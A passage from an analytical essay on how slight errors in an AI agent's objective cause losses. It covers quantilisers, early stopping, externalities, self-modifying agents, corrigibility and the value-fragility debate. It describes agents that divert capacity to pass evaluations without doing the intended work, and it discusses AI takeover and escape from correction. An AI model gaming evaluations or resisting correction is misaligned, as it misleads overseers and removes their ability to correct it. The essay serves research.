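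The 2025 and 2026 measurements described earlier do not fill this gap either. RewardBench 2 measured accuracy, which ignores the size of an error. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues measured exponents very close to 2, but for average losses over many linear problems, not for a trained system with a curved utility.

### Optimising less

If tests can't exclude rare large errors, a designer can limit how hard the agent searches for them. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues does this for linear rewards by ending training when the proxy's rate of gain drops below a threshold. They prove that the threshold is exact, meaning that training past it would lower at least one true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy. If the proxy's rate of gain keeps shrinking during training, stopping there also gives the best worst case. Stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, but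 the loss was smaller when the assumed angle was small, so the rule is most useful for a proxy that is already good.

Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser takes options from a base distribution, such as the choices people already make, ranks them by V, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. If a certain kind of option has probability p under the base distribution, the quantiliser picks it with probability at most p/q, because it spreads its choice over a share q of that distribution. So however wrong V is, the quantiliser causes at most 1/q times the average harm of the base distribution.

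The maximiser loses 1 on the spiked objective from the first table. To show how much this protection helps, the next table gives the average loss on the same objective for a quantiliser whose base is uniform over all outcomes.

| Fraction q | Chance of landing on the spike | Loss with the spiked objective | Loss with a perfect objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| 20% | 0.7% | 0.020 | 0.013 |
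| 10% | 1.0% | 0.014 | 0.0033 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.020 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 9.4% | 0.094 | 0.00003 |

With a perfect objective, the welfare lost to caution is q²/3, which is small unless q is large. With the spike, a q of about 10% works best. If q is below about 0.09%, the overrated outcomes fill the whole top fraction, and the quantiliser does as badly as the maximiser.

Caution loses much more utility when good outcomes are rare in the base distribution. Suppose the agent sets ten independent quantities, and true utility is the average of ten curves like this one. Even with a perfect objective, a quantiliser with q = 10% then loses about 0.18, compared with 0.33 for a random choice, because almost no random setting gets all ten quantities nearly right. Lowering q would reduce this loss but weaken the guarantee. A quantiliser is therefore least useful for finding solutions that people would almost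 never try.

Other forms of limited optimisation have similar guarantees. If a chatbot writes N answers and a reward model picks one, the chance of any kind of answer rises at most N-fold, since at least one of the N has to be of that kind. This may partly explain why accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of picking answers better than those of training. With a penalty on moving away from a reference policy, the chance rises by a factor of at most exp(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty and the reward runs from 0 to 1. A bad answer can become at most 148 times as likely when λ = 0.2, but the limit rises to about 5 × 10²¹ when λ = 0.02, which is too high to give any practical protection.

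Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can also help. However few bits of information the designer can provide, some proxy and level of optimisation pressure let the agent do better on average than it could with no information. The theorem requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. It shows only that such a level exists, so a designer would still have to find it.

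Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit. They add that a perfect specification would not remove the problem, because the model, the data and the search are all imperfect, so training never produces a system that exactly maximises its objective. Their case rests on argument rather than measurement, and it applies when the designer knows nothing about the error. But a designer with a reliable limit on the angle between two linear rewards can calculate a safe stopping point. The best q in the table depends on the width of the spike, which a designer would not know, but the p/q guarantee requires only a base distribution that rarely does harm.

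## What if others are affected, or the errors build up?

The losses discussed so far fall on the people whose utility the agent is supposed to maximise, and most come from a single choice. A small step away from the optimum reduces these people's welfare only slightly because their utility is flat there. Other people's utility usually isn't flat at that point, and an agent that acts many times can repeat its mistakes or make them permanent.

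### Firms that leave their prices alone

In 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used the flat top of the profit curve to help explain recessions. In their models, some "near-rational" firms keep their old prices and wages when total spending in the economy changes. Each of these firms loses a second-order amount of profit, but output and employment change by a first-order amount.

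For example, suppose a firm makes each unit for 2 and sells 10 − p units at price p. Its profit, (p − 2)(10 − p), peaks at a price of 6, where it sells 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose total spending falls by about 1%, and the firm's costs and its customers' budgets fall in proportion. The firm should cut its price by 1%. If it doesn't, its price is 1% too high relative to everything else, which has the same effect as charging 6.06 before the fall.

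1. The firm sells 3.94 units, a drop of 1.5%.
2. Its profit falls from 16 to 15.9964, a loss of 0.0036, or about 0.02%.
3. Buyers lose 0.2382, measured by what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.
4. The total loss is 0.2418, about 67 times the firm's own loss.

If changing the price costs the firm 0.01, it does better to keep the old price, even though a change would be worth 24 times that cost to the firm and its buyers together. Mankiw (1985) studies this case in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*. Menu costs are the costs of changing a price, such as printing new catalogues. For a 1% fall in demand, he finds that the social gain from a price cut is 23 times the firm's gain if a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 10%, and over 200 times if it reduces sales by about 2%. The ratio grows without limit as the fall in demand shrinks, because the firm's gain is second-order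 in the size of the fall, while the social gain is first-order.

Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1985) reach a similar conclusion for an economy of many firms, each with some control over its own price. They trace the large effects on output and welfare to an "aggregate demand externality", in which each firm's pricing affects the demand that other firms face.

In the example, the social loss is first-order because the monopoly price already keeps output too low. The fourth unit is worth 6 to its buyer and costs 2 to make, so each unit of lost output reduces welfare by about 4. If the price is e too high, total welfare changes by −4e − ½e². A price that is 1% too low therefore raises welfare by 0.2382, even though the firm still loses 0.0036. Mankiw finds the same asymmetry. An unexpected fall in demand always reduces welfare, possibly by much more than the menu cost, while an unexpected rise reduces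 it by no more than the menu cost and may increase it.

*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* shows that near-rational firms can make output fluctuate in a competitive market, not just under monopoly, if some of them expand hiring and production whenever demand rises. But in a competitive market with no other distortion, the last unit is worth exactly what it costs to make, so a first-order change in output causes only a second-order loss of welfare.

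### When someone else's utility has a slope

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let U be the household's utility, let E be the utility of everyone else the choice affects, and let W = U + E. If the agent misses the household's optimum x∗ by a small distance d, then

change in W ≈ E′(x∗)·d + ½(U″(x∗) + E″(x∗))·d².

The slope of U is zero at x∗, so U contributes no term proportional to d, which is the envelope theorem again. E does contribute one, unless its slope is also zero there. The sign of that term depends on the direction of the error, so a small error can help other people as easily as it can harm them.

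Suppose the household's utility at temperature x is −(x − 20)², and the smoke from each extra degree lowers the neighbours' utility by 0.5.

| Thermostat error | Household | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree too warm | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 too warm | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 too warm | −0.0001 | −0.005 | −0.0051 |
| 0.1 too cold | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 1 degree too cold | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

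For errors below half a degree, the effect on the neighbours is larger than the effect on the household. The best temperature for everyone together is 19.75 degrees, so a thermostat set to the household's ideal temperature loses 0.0625 in combined welfare.

The square law still holds if we measure the loss from that joint optimum. Let h be the harm to others per unit, μ the curvature of U, and ε the amount by which the agent overrates each unit. The joint loss is

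(h + ε)²/(2μ) = h²/(2μ) + hε/μ + ε²/(2μ).

The first term is the waste that remains when V matches U exactly, and the last is the household's own loss. The middle term is first-order in ε. Making V a better copy of U reduces ε but not h, because U doesn't include the neighbours. Existing distortions enter the formula in the same way. In the earlier example of a tax on trade, h is the tax already in place, and for the monopolist it is the gap of 4 between a unit's value and its cost.

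### Private and social returns to AI

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, applies this reasoning to firms that use AI agents. Each firm's owner installs computing capacity and hands it to an agent. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a proxy score, such as one it can earn by passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. It therefore diverts some capacity from useful work to the proxy task. As agents across all firms divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output becomes more likely.

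Owners anticipate how their own agents will behave, but they take wages and the common risk as given. Pinter splits the welfare effect of one more unit of capacity, installed by all firms together, into four parts. One is the owners' own marginal gain, which is zero at their chosen level of capacity. The other three are gaps between the private and social returns:

- **Price gap.** When all firms expand, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work needs those workers, so it becomes less profitable and agents divert more of the new capacity.
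- **Incentive gap.** More diversion makes the common loss more likely. That lowers the expected profit from useful work but not the proxy score, which encourages still more diversion.
- **Direct-risk gap.** The common loss also destroys income, and no single owner counts the increase in its probability.

In the one-sector model, all three gaps are negative if agents divert some capacity and the feedback through risk is not too strong. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 and brings its owner a benefit of 0.200, so the owner's net gain from it is zero. Its social benefit is only 0.141, so a small coordinated cut raises welfare by about 0.059 per unit of capacity removed.

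With two sectors, extra AI capacity can raise welfare instead of lowering it. If device makers install more AI capacity, software becomes scarce relative to devices and its price rises. Software agents then move some capacity back to useful work. In one example, each extra unit of capacity raises welfare by 0.011 in the sector that diverts little and lowers it by 0.066 in the sector that diverts most of its capacity. Pinter tried 27 combinations of weights on the proxy scores, and expanding the low-diversion sector raised welfare in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25, total diversion did not fall, but the benefit from prices outweighed the extra risk.

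In the model, other agents' behaviour can also magnify the effect of a small change in the objective. In another example, an agent may divert nothing while its weight on the proxy score is below 0.020, because useful work is worth more. At this corner solution, small changes in the weight need not change its behaviour. At a weight of 0.023, the market can settle with 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity diverted. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome remains. If most agents divert, a common loss is likely, so the others can expect little reward from useful work and have more reason to divert too.

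That example is extreme because the common loss destroys 99% of output. Pinter also asked four language models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers led to a single outcome with relatively little diversion, though he presents this as exploratory, not as an estimate.

Better specification also has side effects. In one extension, owners can pay for checks that reduce an agent's weight on the proxy score. When all firms do this, useful production expands, wages rise and part of the benefit disappears. Without the common risk, owners would buy slightly more checking than is best for society. With it, moving a little money from capacity to checking raises welfare.

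### Errors that repeat

An agent that acts every day can repeat the same mistake every day, but the earlier bound from Tětek and colleagues limits its total loss to 2ε/(1 − γ). Here and in the rest of this section, γ is the discount factor (written β earlier), not the curvature parameter, and ε is the largest error in utility at any one step, not the gradient error. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1.

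With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 2. The most that any agent can earn is 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the loss is at most 2% of that maximum. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of 10, again 2%. Raising γ increases the maximum loss and the maximum earnings by the same factor. The bound is tight, because the agent in the earlier two-action example may take the worse action at every step.

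When an error repeats every day, the total loss is still proportional to the square of the error. A thermostat that is always 0.1 degrees off causes a loss of 0.01 a day, or 1 in total when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Halving the error cuts that total to a quarter.

### Errors that cancel

If the thermostat is 0.1 degrees too warm one day and 0.1 too cold the next, the household loses 0.01 each day, because both errors have the same square. These second-order losses add up over time. The neighbours lose 0.05 on the first day and gain it back on the second, so the first-order effect on them cancels.

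The same holds for the monopolist. If its price is 1% too high as often as it is 1% too low, the average loss to the firm and its buyers is only 0.0018. (The example ignores the effect of one firm's price on the demand for other firms' goods, which can make the average loss much larger.)

Whether errors cancel out matters more when they accumulate in a stock. Suppose the agent orders fuel each week to replace what the household burns, but misjudges the amount by 0.1 units and never checks the tank. The household's welfare loss is the square of the difference between the tank's level and the ideal level.

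| Weekly errors | Loss in week 10 | Loss in week 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 too much | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 too much or too little, at random | 0.1 on average | 1 on average |
| Alternately too much and too little | 0 | 0 |

The loss is still proportional to the square of the weekly error. But a steady bias multiplies the loss by the square of the number of weeks, while random errors multiply it only by the number of weeks. An agent that measured the tank before each order would stop the errors from accumulating, and its loss in any week would be 0.01.

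### Choices that cannot be undone

Some errors take away later options. Suppose the household values its garden at 0.051 a year, but the agent thinks the figure is 0.049. Someone offers to rent the garden for 0.05 a year, or to buy it for a single payment of 5. With γ = 0.99, the two offers have the same value, and the agent would accept either. In both cases, the household eventually loses 0.1.

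If someone corrects the agent after a year, the household can end the lease, having lost only 0.001. If the agent sold the garden, the correction comes too late and the household loses the full 0.1. The bound 2ε/(1 − γ) covers both cases because it does not account for correction. It also requires V to be accurate about every future, including those without a garden.

Errors in the agent's model of the world can do more damage than errors in its utility function. In one of Tětek and colleagues' constructions, the agent earns 1 at every step until an action fails, and nothing after that. One action never fails and the other fails 2% of the time. The agent believes that both fail 1% of the time, so it may always take the risky one. If it does, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, it loses about two-thirds of the value available. An error of the same size in utility would lose at most 2%.

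An agent that discounts the future too heavily can also give up later options too readily. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. The agent then places 52% of all value in the first seven steps, so it would choose seven good steps followed by nothing rather than seven empty steps followed by good ones forever. Under the correct weights, that choice loses 86% of the maximum value. This error shortens the agent's horizon about tenfold, but a discount factor of 0.98, which only halves the horizon, can still lose about 42%.

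### Agents that change themselves

A self-modifying agent can change the rules by which it will act later. In Tětek and colleagues' model, the agent chooses an action at every step, along with the policy it will use to choose the next one. Earlier work by Everitt and others had shown that being able to change its policy does not harm a perfectly rational agent.

Tětek and colleagues prove that this conclusion still holds when the utility function is slightly wrong, provided the agent maximises it perfectly. The agent rejects any modification that looks worse by its own V, so the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) holds at every later time and self-modification does not make the worst case any worse.

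The result is different for an agent that optimises imperfectly, even if V equals U. Suppose that, at the start, the agent's plan falls short of the best total discounted value by at most s. A loss of L at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)·L at the start, so the agent can accept a very large loss far in the future and still stay within s. By step t, its expected loss, measured from that step onwards, can reach

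s/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

For example, let γ be 0.9 and s be 0.1% of the maximum. The possible loss is 2.4% at step 31, 19% at step 51 and 100% from step 67 onwards. With γ = 0.99 and the same starting percentage, the loss becomes total only at step 689. The proof that such losses can occur uses a chain of policies, each handing over to the next. The early policies act well, but from some step onwards they all take the worst action.

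This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate so badly. If people really care that much less about the future, the loss is as small as it looks from the start. The loss is serious if a designer added discounting only to make planning easier. The model also assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that people cannot correct it.

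*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies goals that would allow such correction. It defines a goal as interruptible if the agent accepts updates and the chance of an update through a designated channel never changes which actions are best for the agent. A goal is recursively corrigible if this requirement also holds for any new agents that the goal gives the agent a reason to create.

An agent needs to be able to learn from corrections as well as accept them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on work by Wang and others on agents that modify how they learn. A change that improves performance now can make later feedback less effective. For example, the agent's model can become so flexible that it fits a limited set of corrections without applying them to new cases. In their analysis, guarantees that the agent can learn from any distribution of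 data hold only if every model it can reach by modifying itself stays within a common capacity limit.

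## Does diminishing returns answer the claim that human value is fragile?

Yudkowsky (2009) makes this claim in *Value is Fragile*. He holds that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals in reliable detail. A strange future could still be a success by his standard, such as a galaxy of beings with pleasures nobody today could imagine. But he expects a future without human values to be dull, like a universe full of paperclips.

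Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one thing from an otherwise complete set of values. A mind without boredom replays a single excellent experience forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery or love, but not its connection to anything real, only simulates both. A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he is unsure that this last case is possible. He adds that not every such loss would destroy all value, but that more than one of them would do so on its own.

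These examples concern the loss of a whole dimension of value, but Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim about small changes. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes him as saying that the value produced by an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness "falls off rapidly" once someone starts to mutate it. Yudkowsky has also compared a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they meant to call.

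Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility more broadly: slightly different value systems, human or not, tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He separates this from the question of whether people with slightly different psychologies would reach the same values after reflection. He guesses that small variations on one person often would.

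For a powerful agent, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent can bring about an enormous range of outcomes and searches hard for the one with the highest V.
2. V differs from U, at least slightly.
3. The outcome with the highest V is therefore far from the one with the highest U.
4. Outcomes that far from the best are nearly all worthless by U.
5. Nobody corrects V before the results become permanent.

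The square law is a reason to doubt that a slight difference in the objective leads to a distant outcome. If U is strongly concave and the gradient error is small, the agent's choice must be close to the best one.

Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for that step is "extremal Goodhart". V and U may be correlated across familiar outcomes, but an extreme optimiser searches a much larger space, where the correlation breaks down. A maximal V then does not predict U, so the expected U is the same as at a random point, and a random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing. Carlsmith points out that this argument needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results supply part of that account by showing that the harm from strict selection depends on how common very large errors are.

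### Too little boredom, or none

Katja Grace objected that the standard examples leave out a value entirely, whereas the argument is supposed to cover any error. She compared them to describing a face without mentioning the nostrils. She expected a system that learned about faces from examples to make mistakes too, but much milder ones, and she expected the same of a system that learned about human flourishing.

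Boredom is a good test of this objection because it is itself a form of diminishing returns. Suppose a future has room for a million kinds of experience, and the logarithm of their quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so quality typically varies by about 10%. The true curvature parameter γ is 0.5, which means that four times as long on one experience is worth only twice as much. The agent knows the quality of every experience but has the wrong γ, which we can call γ̂. By the earlier rule, it gives each experience time in proportion to its quality raised to the power 1/γ̂. With many experiences, the fraction of attainable utility lost is

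1 − exp(−(0.1²/8)(1/γ̂ − 2)²).

| Agent's γ̂ (true value 0.5) | Utility lost |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.01 | About 99% |
| 0 | 99.8% |

(The formula breaks down when γ̂ is close to zero, because a few experiences then take most of the time. The last two rows allow for this.)

An agent with no boredom destroys nearly everything, as Yudkowsky said, but one with half the normal amount does almost no harm. In a later version of the argument, he imagined aliens whose boredom was merely "much lower" than ours. In this model, the loss depends on how much lower it is. An agent with a fifth of the true γ loses 8% of welfare, while one with a fiftieth loses almost all of it. The loss also depends on how much the experiences differ. If their quality varied by 30%, an agent with a γ̂ of 0.1 would lose about half.

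An agent might avoid repetition for practical reasons even if it never felt bored. Yudkowsky answers that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found. In response to *On the fragility of values*, a commenter similarly pointed out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. But by-products like this appear only as long as they help with something else. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a value that competes with the agent's goals for resources gets none.

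One weakness of Grace's comparison with faces is that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the most face-like image possible, and only the second resembles what a maximiser does. In the discussion of her essay, one participant suggested that it would be a good sign for learned values if the image that most strongly triggers a cat classifier looked like a cat. The participant also quoted research in which unconstrained optimisation of this kind had produced noise that people don't recognise as anything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to a similar worry that image collections are too poor for a system to learn the concepts people use. He predicted that a system trained on much richer data, including touch and interaction, would learn a concept of a tree close to the human one.

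Grace also questioned the assumption that nobody could correct the agent. She argued that if AI systems gain influence gradually, the result depends on how fast people can correct them compared with how fast their influence grows. She thought the systems might be aligned well enough by the time any errors became permanent to produce a wonderful future, though not the best one.

### What "slightly" depends on

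John Wentworth replied to Grace that "slightly" has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure distance. Two descriptions of value that seem close to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or vice versa. He thought value might not be very fragile by the human measure of closeness. But it is fragile by many mathematically simple measures, and nobody knows how to write down the human one.

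The earlier comparison of a tilted, a rippled and a spiked objective supports him, since the three ranked differently under different measures. But not every measure of error is arbitrary. If V and U are on a common scale, a small uniform error guarantees a small loss, whatever concepts the agent uses internally. *On the fragility of values* uses this kind of measure. It considers an agent that maximises W + U, where W is some other goal, and concludes that the resulting world is good as long as one unit of utility is small on U's scale. The same conclusion follows from Perrier's inequality, which limits the loss in U to the range of W. The essay therefore describes values as fairly robust once someone has fully written them out as a utility function, but fragile while they are first being defined.

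Alex Turner objected that people were debating whether value is fragile without saying what was being changed. He treated fragility as sensitivity, so the answer depends on what changes in the goals that steer the future and on how the steering works. A quantiliser and a maximiser with the same flawed objective can produce very different worlds. A recommender system does less damage in a society that already manages such systems well.

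Turner also separated two claims. The first is that if nothing connected to human values steers the future, nobody will have optimised it for those values. The second is that such a future will be nearly worthless, which follows only if a decent world uses resources and most other goals are better served by using them differently.

Wentworth wanted to leave the steering out of the definition. He argued that fragility is a useful concept because researchers can study it once and apply the answer to many scenarios, using a different measure of distance for each. If a single AI system takes over suddenly, the relevant distance depends on which things that system treats as similar. In a world of competing AI-run companies, two outcomes might count as close if they are equally profitable. He and Turner eventually agreed that the question is which changes to U still lead the agent to a choice that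 is nearly optimal under the original U. Wentworth's Hessian model addresses this question for states close to the optimum.

### Diminishing returns to what?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give the fullest recent treatment of how narrow a target a very good future is. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, meaning it is better than a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. They call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are.

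Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at any one time live happy, free lives with almost no suffering around them. Even this future could lose most of its possible value through a mistake its inhabitants never notice. For example, they might mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what wellbeing consists of, or keep the population far too small.

Whether diminishing returns help depends first on how value grows with total resources. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. The reachable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others, so a mostly great future must devote most resources to something very specific.

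On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny, almost straight stretch of the curve. Suppose instead that value is the logarithm of all flourishing, and that others already have a million times as much as humanity could add. Half of humanity's potential contribution is then worth 50.00001% as much as the full contribution, so the curvature makes practically no difference.

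The ceiling can instead apply to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. The table below uses an example with 10²² stars, each either good or equally bad. For the bounded views, x good stars are worth 1 − 2^(−x), and x bad stars are worth minus that amount. The "separate" column applies the formula to good and bad stars separately and adds the results, while the "joint" column applies it to the difference between their numbers.

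| Future | Linear | Bounded, separate | Bounded, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good star | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 good stars | 10⁻²¹ | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| All good except 1 bad star | Almost 1 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| 60% good, 40% bad | 0.2 | 0 | Almost 1 |

The third row is close to an example in the version of the essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, in which one bad part in 10²² is enough to stop a future from being mostly great. Only the joint view is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe. It implies that adding a single common-sense utopia to a million galaxies of bad things, exactly offset by good ones, makes the future mostly great. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Averaging over views gives a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In one example, equal confidence in a linear view and two bounded ones gives a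 common-sense utopia an average value of about 0.53, which would soften the conclusion, but they argue that better ways of comparing the views give more weight to the linear one.

Even on a fussy view, the loss from a slightly wrong objective can be small. On the linear view, an agent that misjudges the value of each use of resources by at most 10% loses at most 18%, by the earlier formula for linear utility. This holds however rare good uses are, because the agent would never mistake a worthless use for the best one. On the separate bounded view, the best number of bad stars is zero. This is a corner solution with slack, so an agent that slightly underrates how bad they are still creates none on purpose. It would do great harm only if it created some by accident or failed to recognise them as bad.

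The square law also depends on a different kind of curvature, diminishing returns to each good relative to the others, which is compatible with linear returns to resources overall. If every star system has an identical household with logarithmic utility and total value is the sum over systems, dividing each household's budget slightly wrongly loses the same small fraction whether there are 10²² systems or one.

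Diminishing returns to total resources matter more when the agent cares only a little about people. Carlsmith suggests that some intrinsic concern for others' values can easily remove the fragility, especially when those values are easy to satisfy. Suppose an agent devotes 1% of the stars to what people value and the rest to its own projects, which are neither good nor bad by human standards. People lose 99% of the possible value on the linear view, but almost none on either bounded view.

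### When value is a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill also model how a single flaw can spoil a future. In their model, a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, five factors are between 0.87 and 0.99, and the sixth is 0.03. The average of the six is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the sixth factor, the product would be about 0.71.

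They then draw five factors at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average future is worth about 0.03, and one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. They put the best feasible future at 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile, but their definition requires the 99.99th. The best feasible future would then be worth about 0.64, and only 0.6% of futures would be more than half as good.

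Nobody chooses the factors in this model. Suppose instead that an agent divides resources among five factors, each proportional to the resources it gets, and that the best division gives each one a fifth. The agent maximises a product in which one factor has an exponent that is too low, so it gives that factor too small a share. If the exponent is 0.9 instead of 1, the agent loses 0.4% of the value. At 0.5 it loses 15%, at 0.1 it loses 73%, and at 0 it loses everything. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this agent behaves exactly like the logarithmic shopper. For small errors, the loss follows the square law.

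More factors do make this kind of value more fragile. Five factors at 0.99 give a product of 0.95, but a hundred give only 0.37. In the shopping household example, the number of goods hardly affected the loss as a fraction of the budget. But here value is proportional to the budget raised to the power of the number of factors, so with a hundred factors a 1% cut in the budget removes 63% of the value.

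Moorhouse and MacAskill do not conclude that a great future is unlikely. In the next essay of the Forethought series, they point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. When few outcomes are good, it matters more that people aim for them, but this doesn't determine how much welfare is lost if their aim is slightly off.

### What each position assumes

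The next table sets out what each position needs in order to be right.

| Position | Curvature of U | Error in V | Missing factor | Optimiser's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's examples | Increases the harm | Total in one dimension | Yes | The whole future, with no correction |
| Carlsmith's broader claim | Too weak to keep the agent near the best outcome | Small for familiar outcomes, large for some others | Not needed | Far beyond familiar outcomes |
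| Grace's doubt | Enough to make a near miss good | Small in every direction | No | Limited by people who can correct the agent |
| Square law | At least μ everywhere | Small in slope at the agent's choice | No | Limits known, and too narrow for U to flatten out |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | Little, in total resources, on most views | None specified, since nobody aims for the best outcome | One very bad factor is enough | All accessible resources |

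As the road example showed, a utility function on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 cannot stay strongly curved over an enormous range. So if human value is bounded, diminishing returns give less protection against an agent with vastly more options, unless V also stays accurate far from anything people have experienced.

Very little of the disagreement is about mathematics. Under the same utility function, a slightly wrong weight can lose almost nothing and a missing one can lose everything, and each side has mostly used the example that suits it. Wentworth's and Turner's points are also mathematical, but they settle how to ask the question. The loss can be calculated once someone specifies U, V, the feasible outcomes and the method of search.

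The dispute between Grace's supporters and critics is mainly about learned objectives. Nobody can calculate from first principles whether training leaves small errors everywhere or a few enormous ones in unfamiliar situations. Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about what would count as an answer. Shah was predicting what is likely to happen. Wentworth thought a prediction nobody could verify was useless for safety, and he compared relying on one to building the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones, without a simulation.

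Other disagreements are moral, such as whether to accept a linear or a bounded view and how bad it would be to lose boredom. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or perfect experiences with no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends' ideal futures would be nearly worthless. The extremal Goodhart argument sets no minimum size for the difference in values, so it seems to apply between any two people as well. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be much better than paperclips by his own standards, which would count against the most general form of the claim, but no one has ever had enough power to test this.
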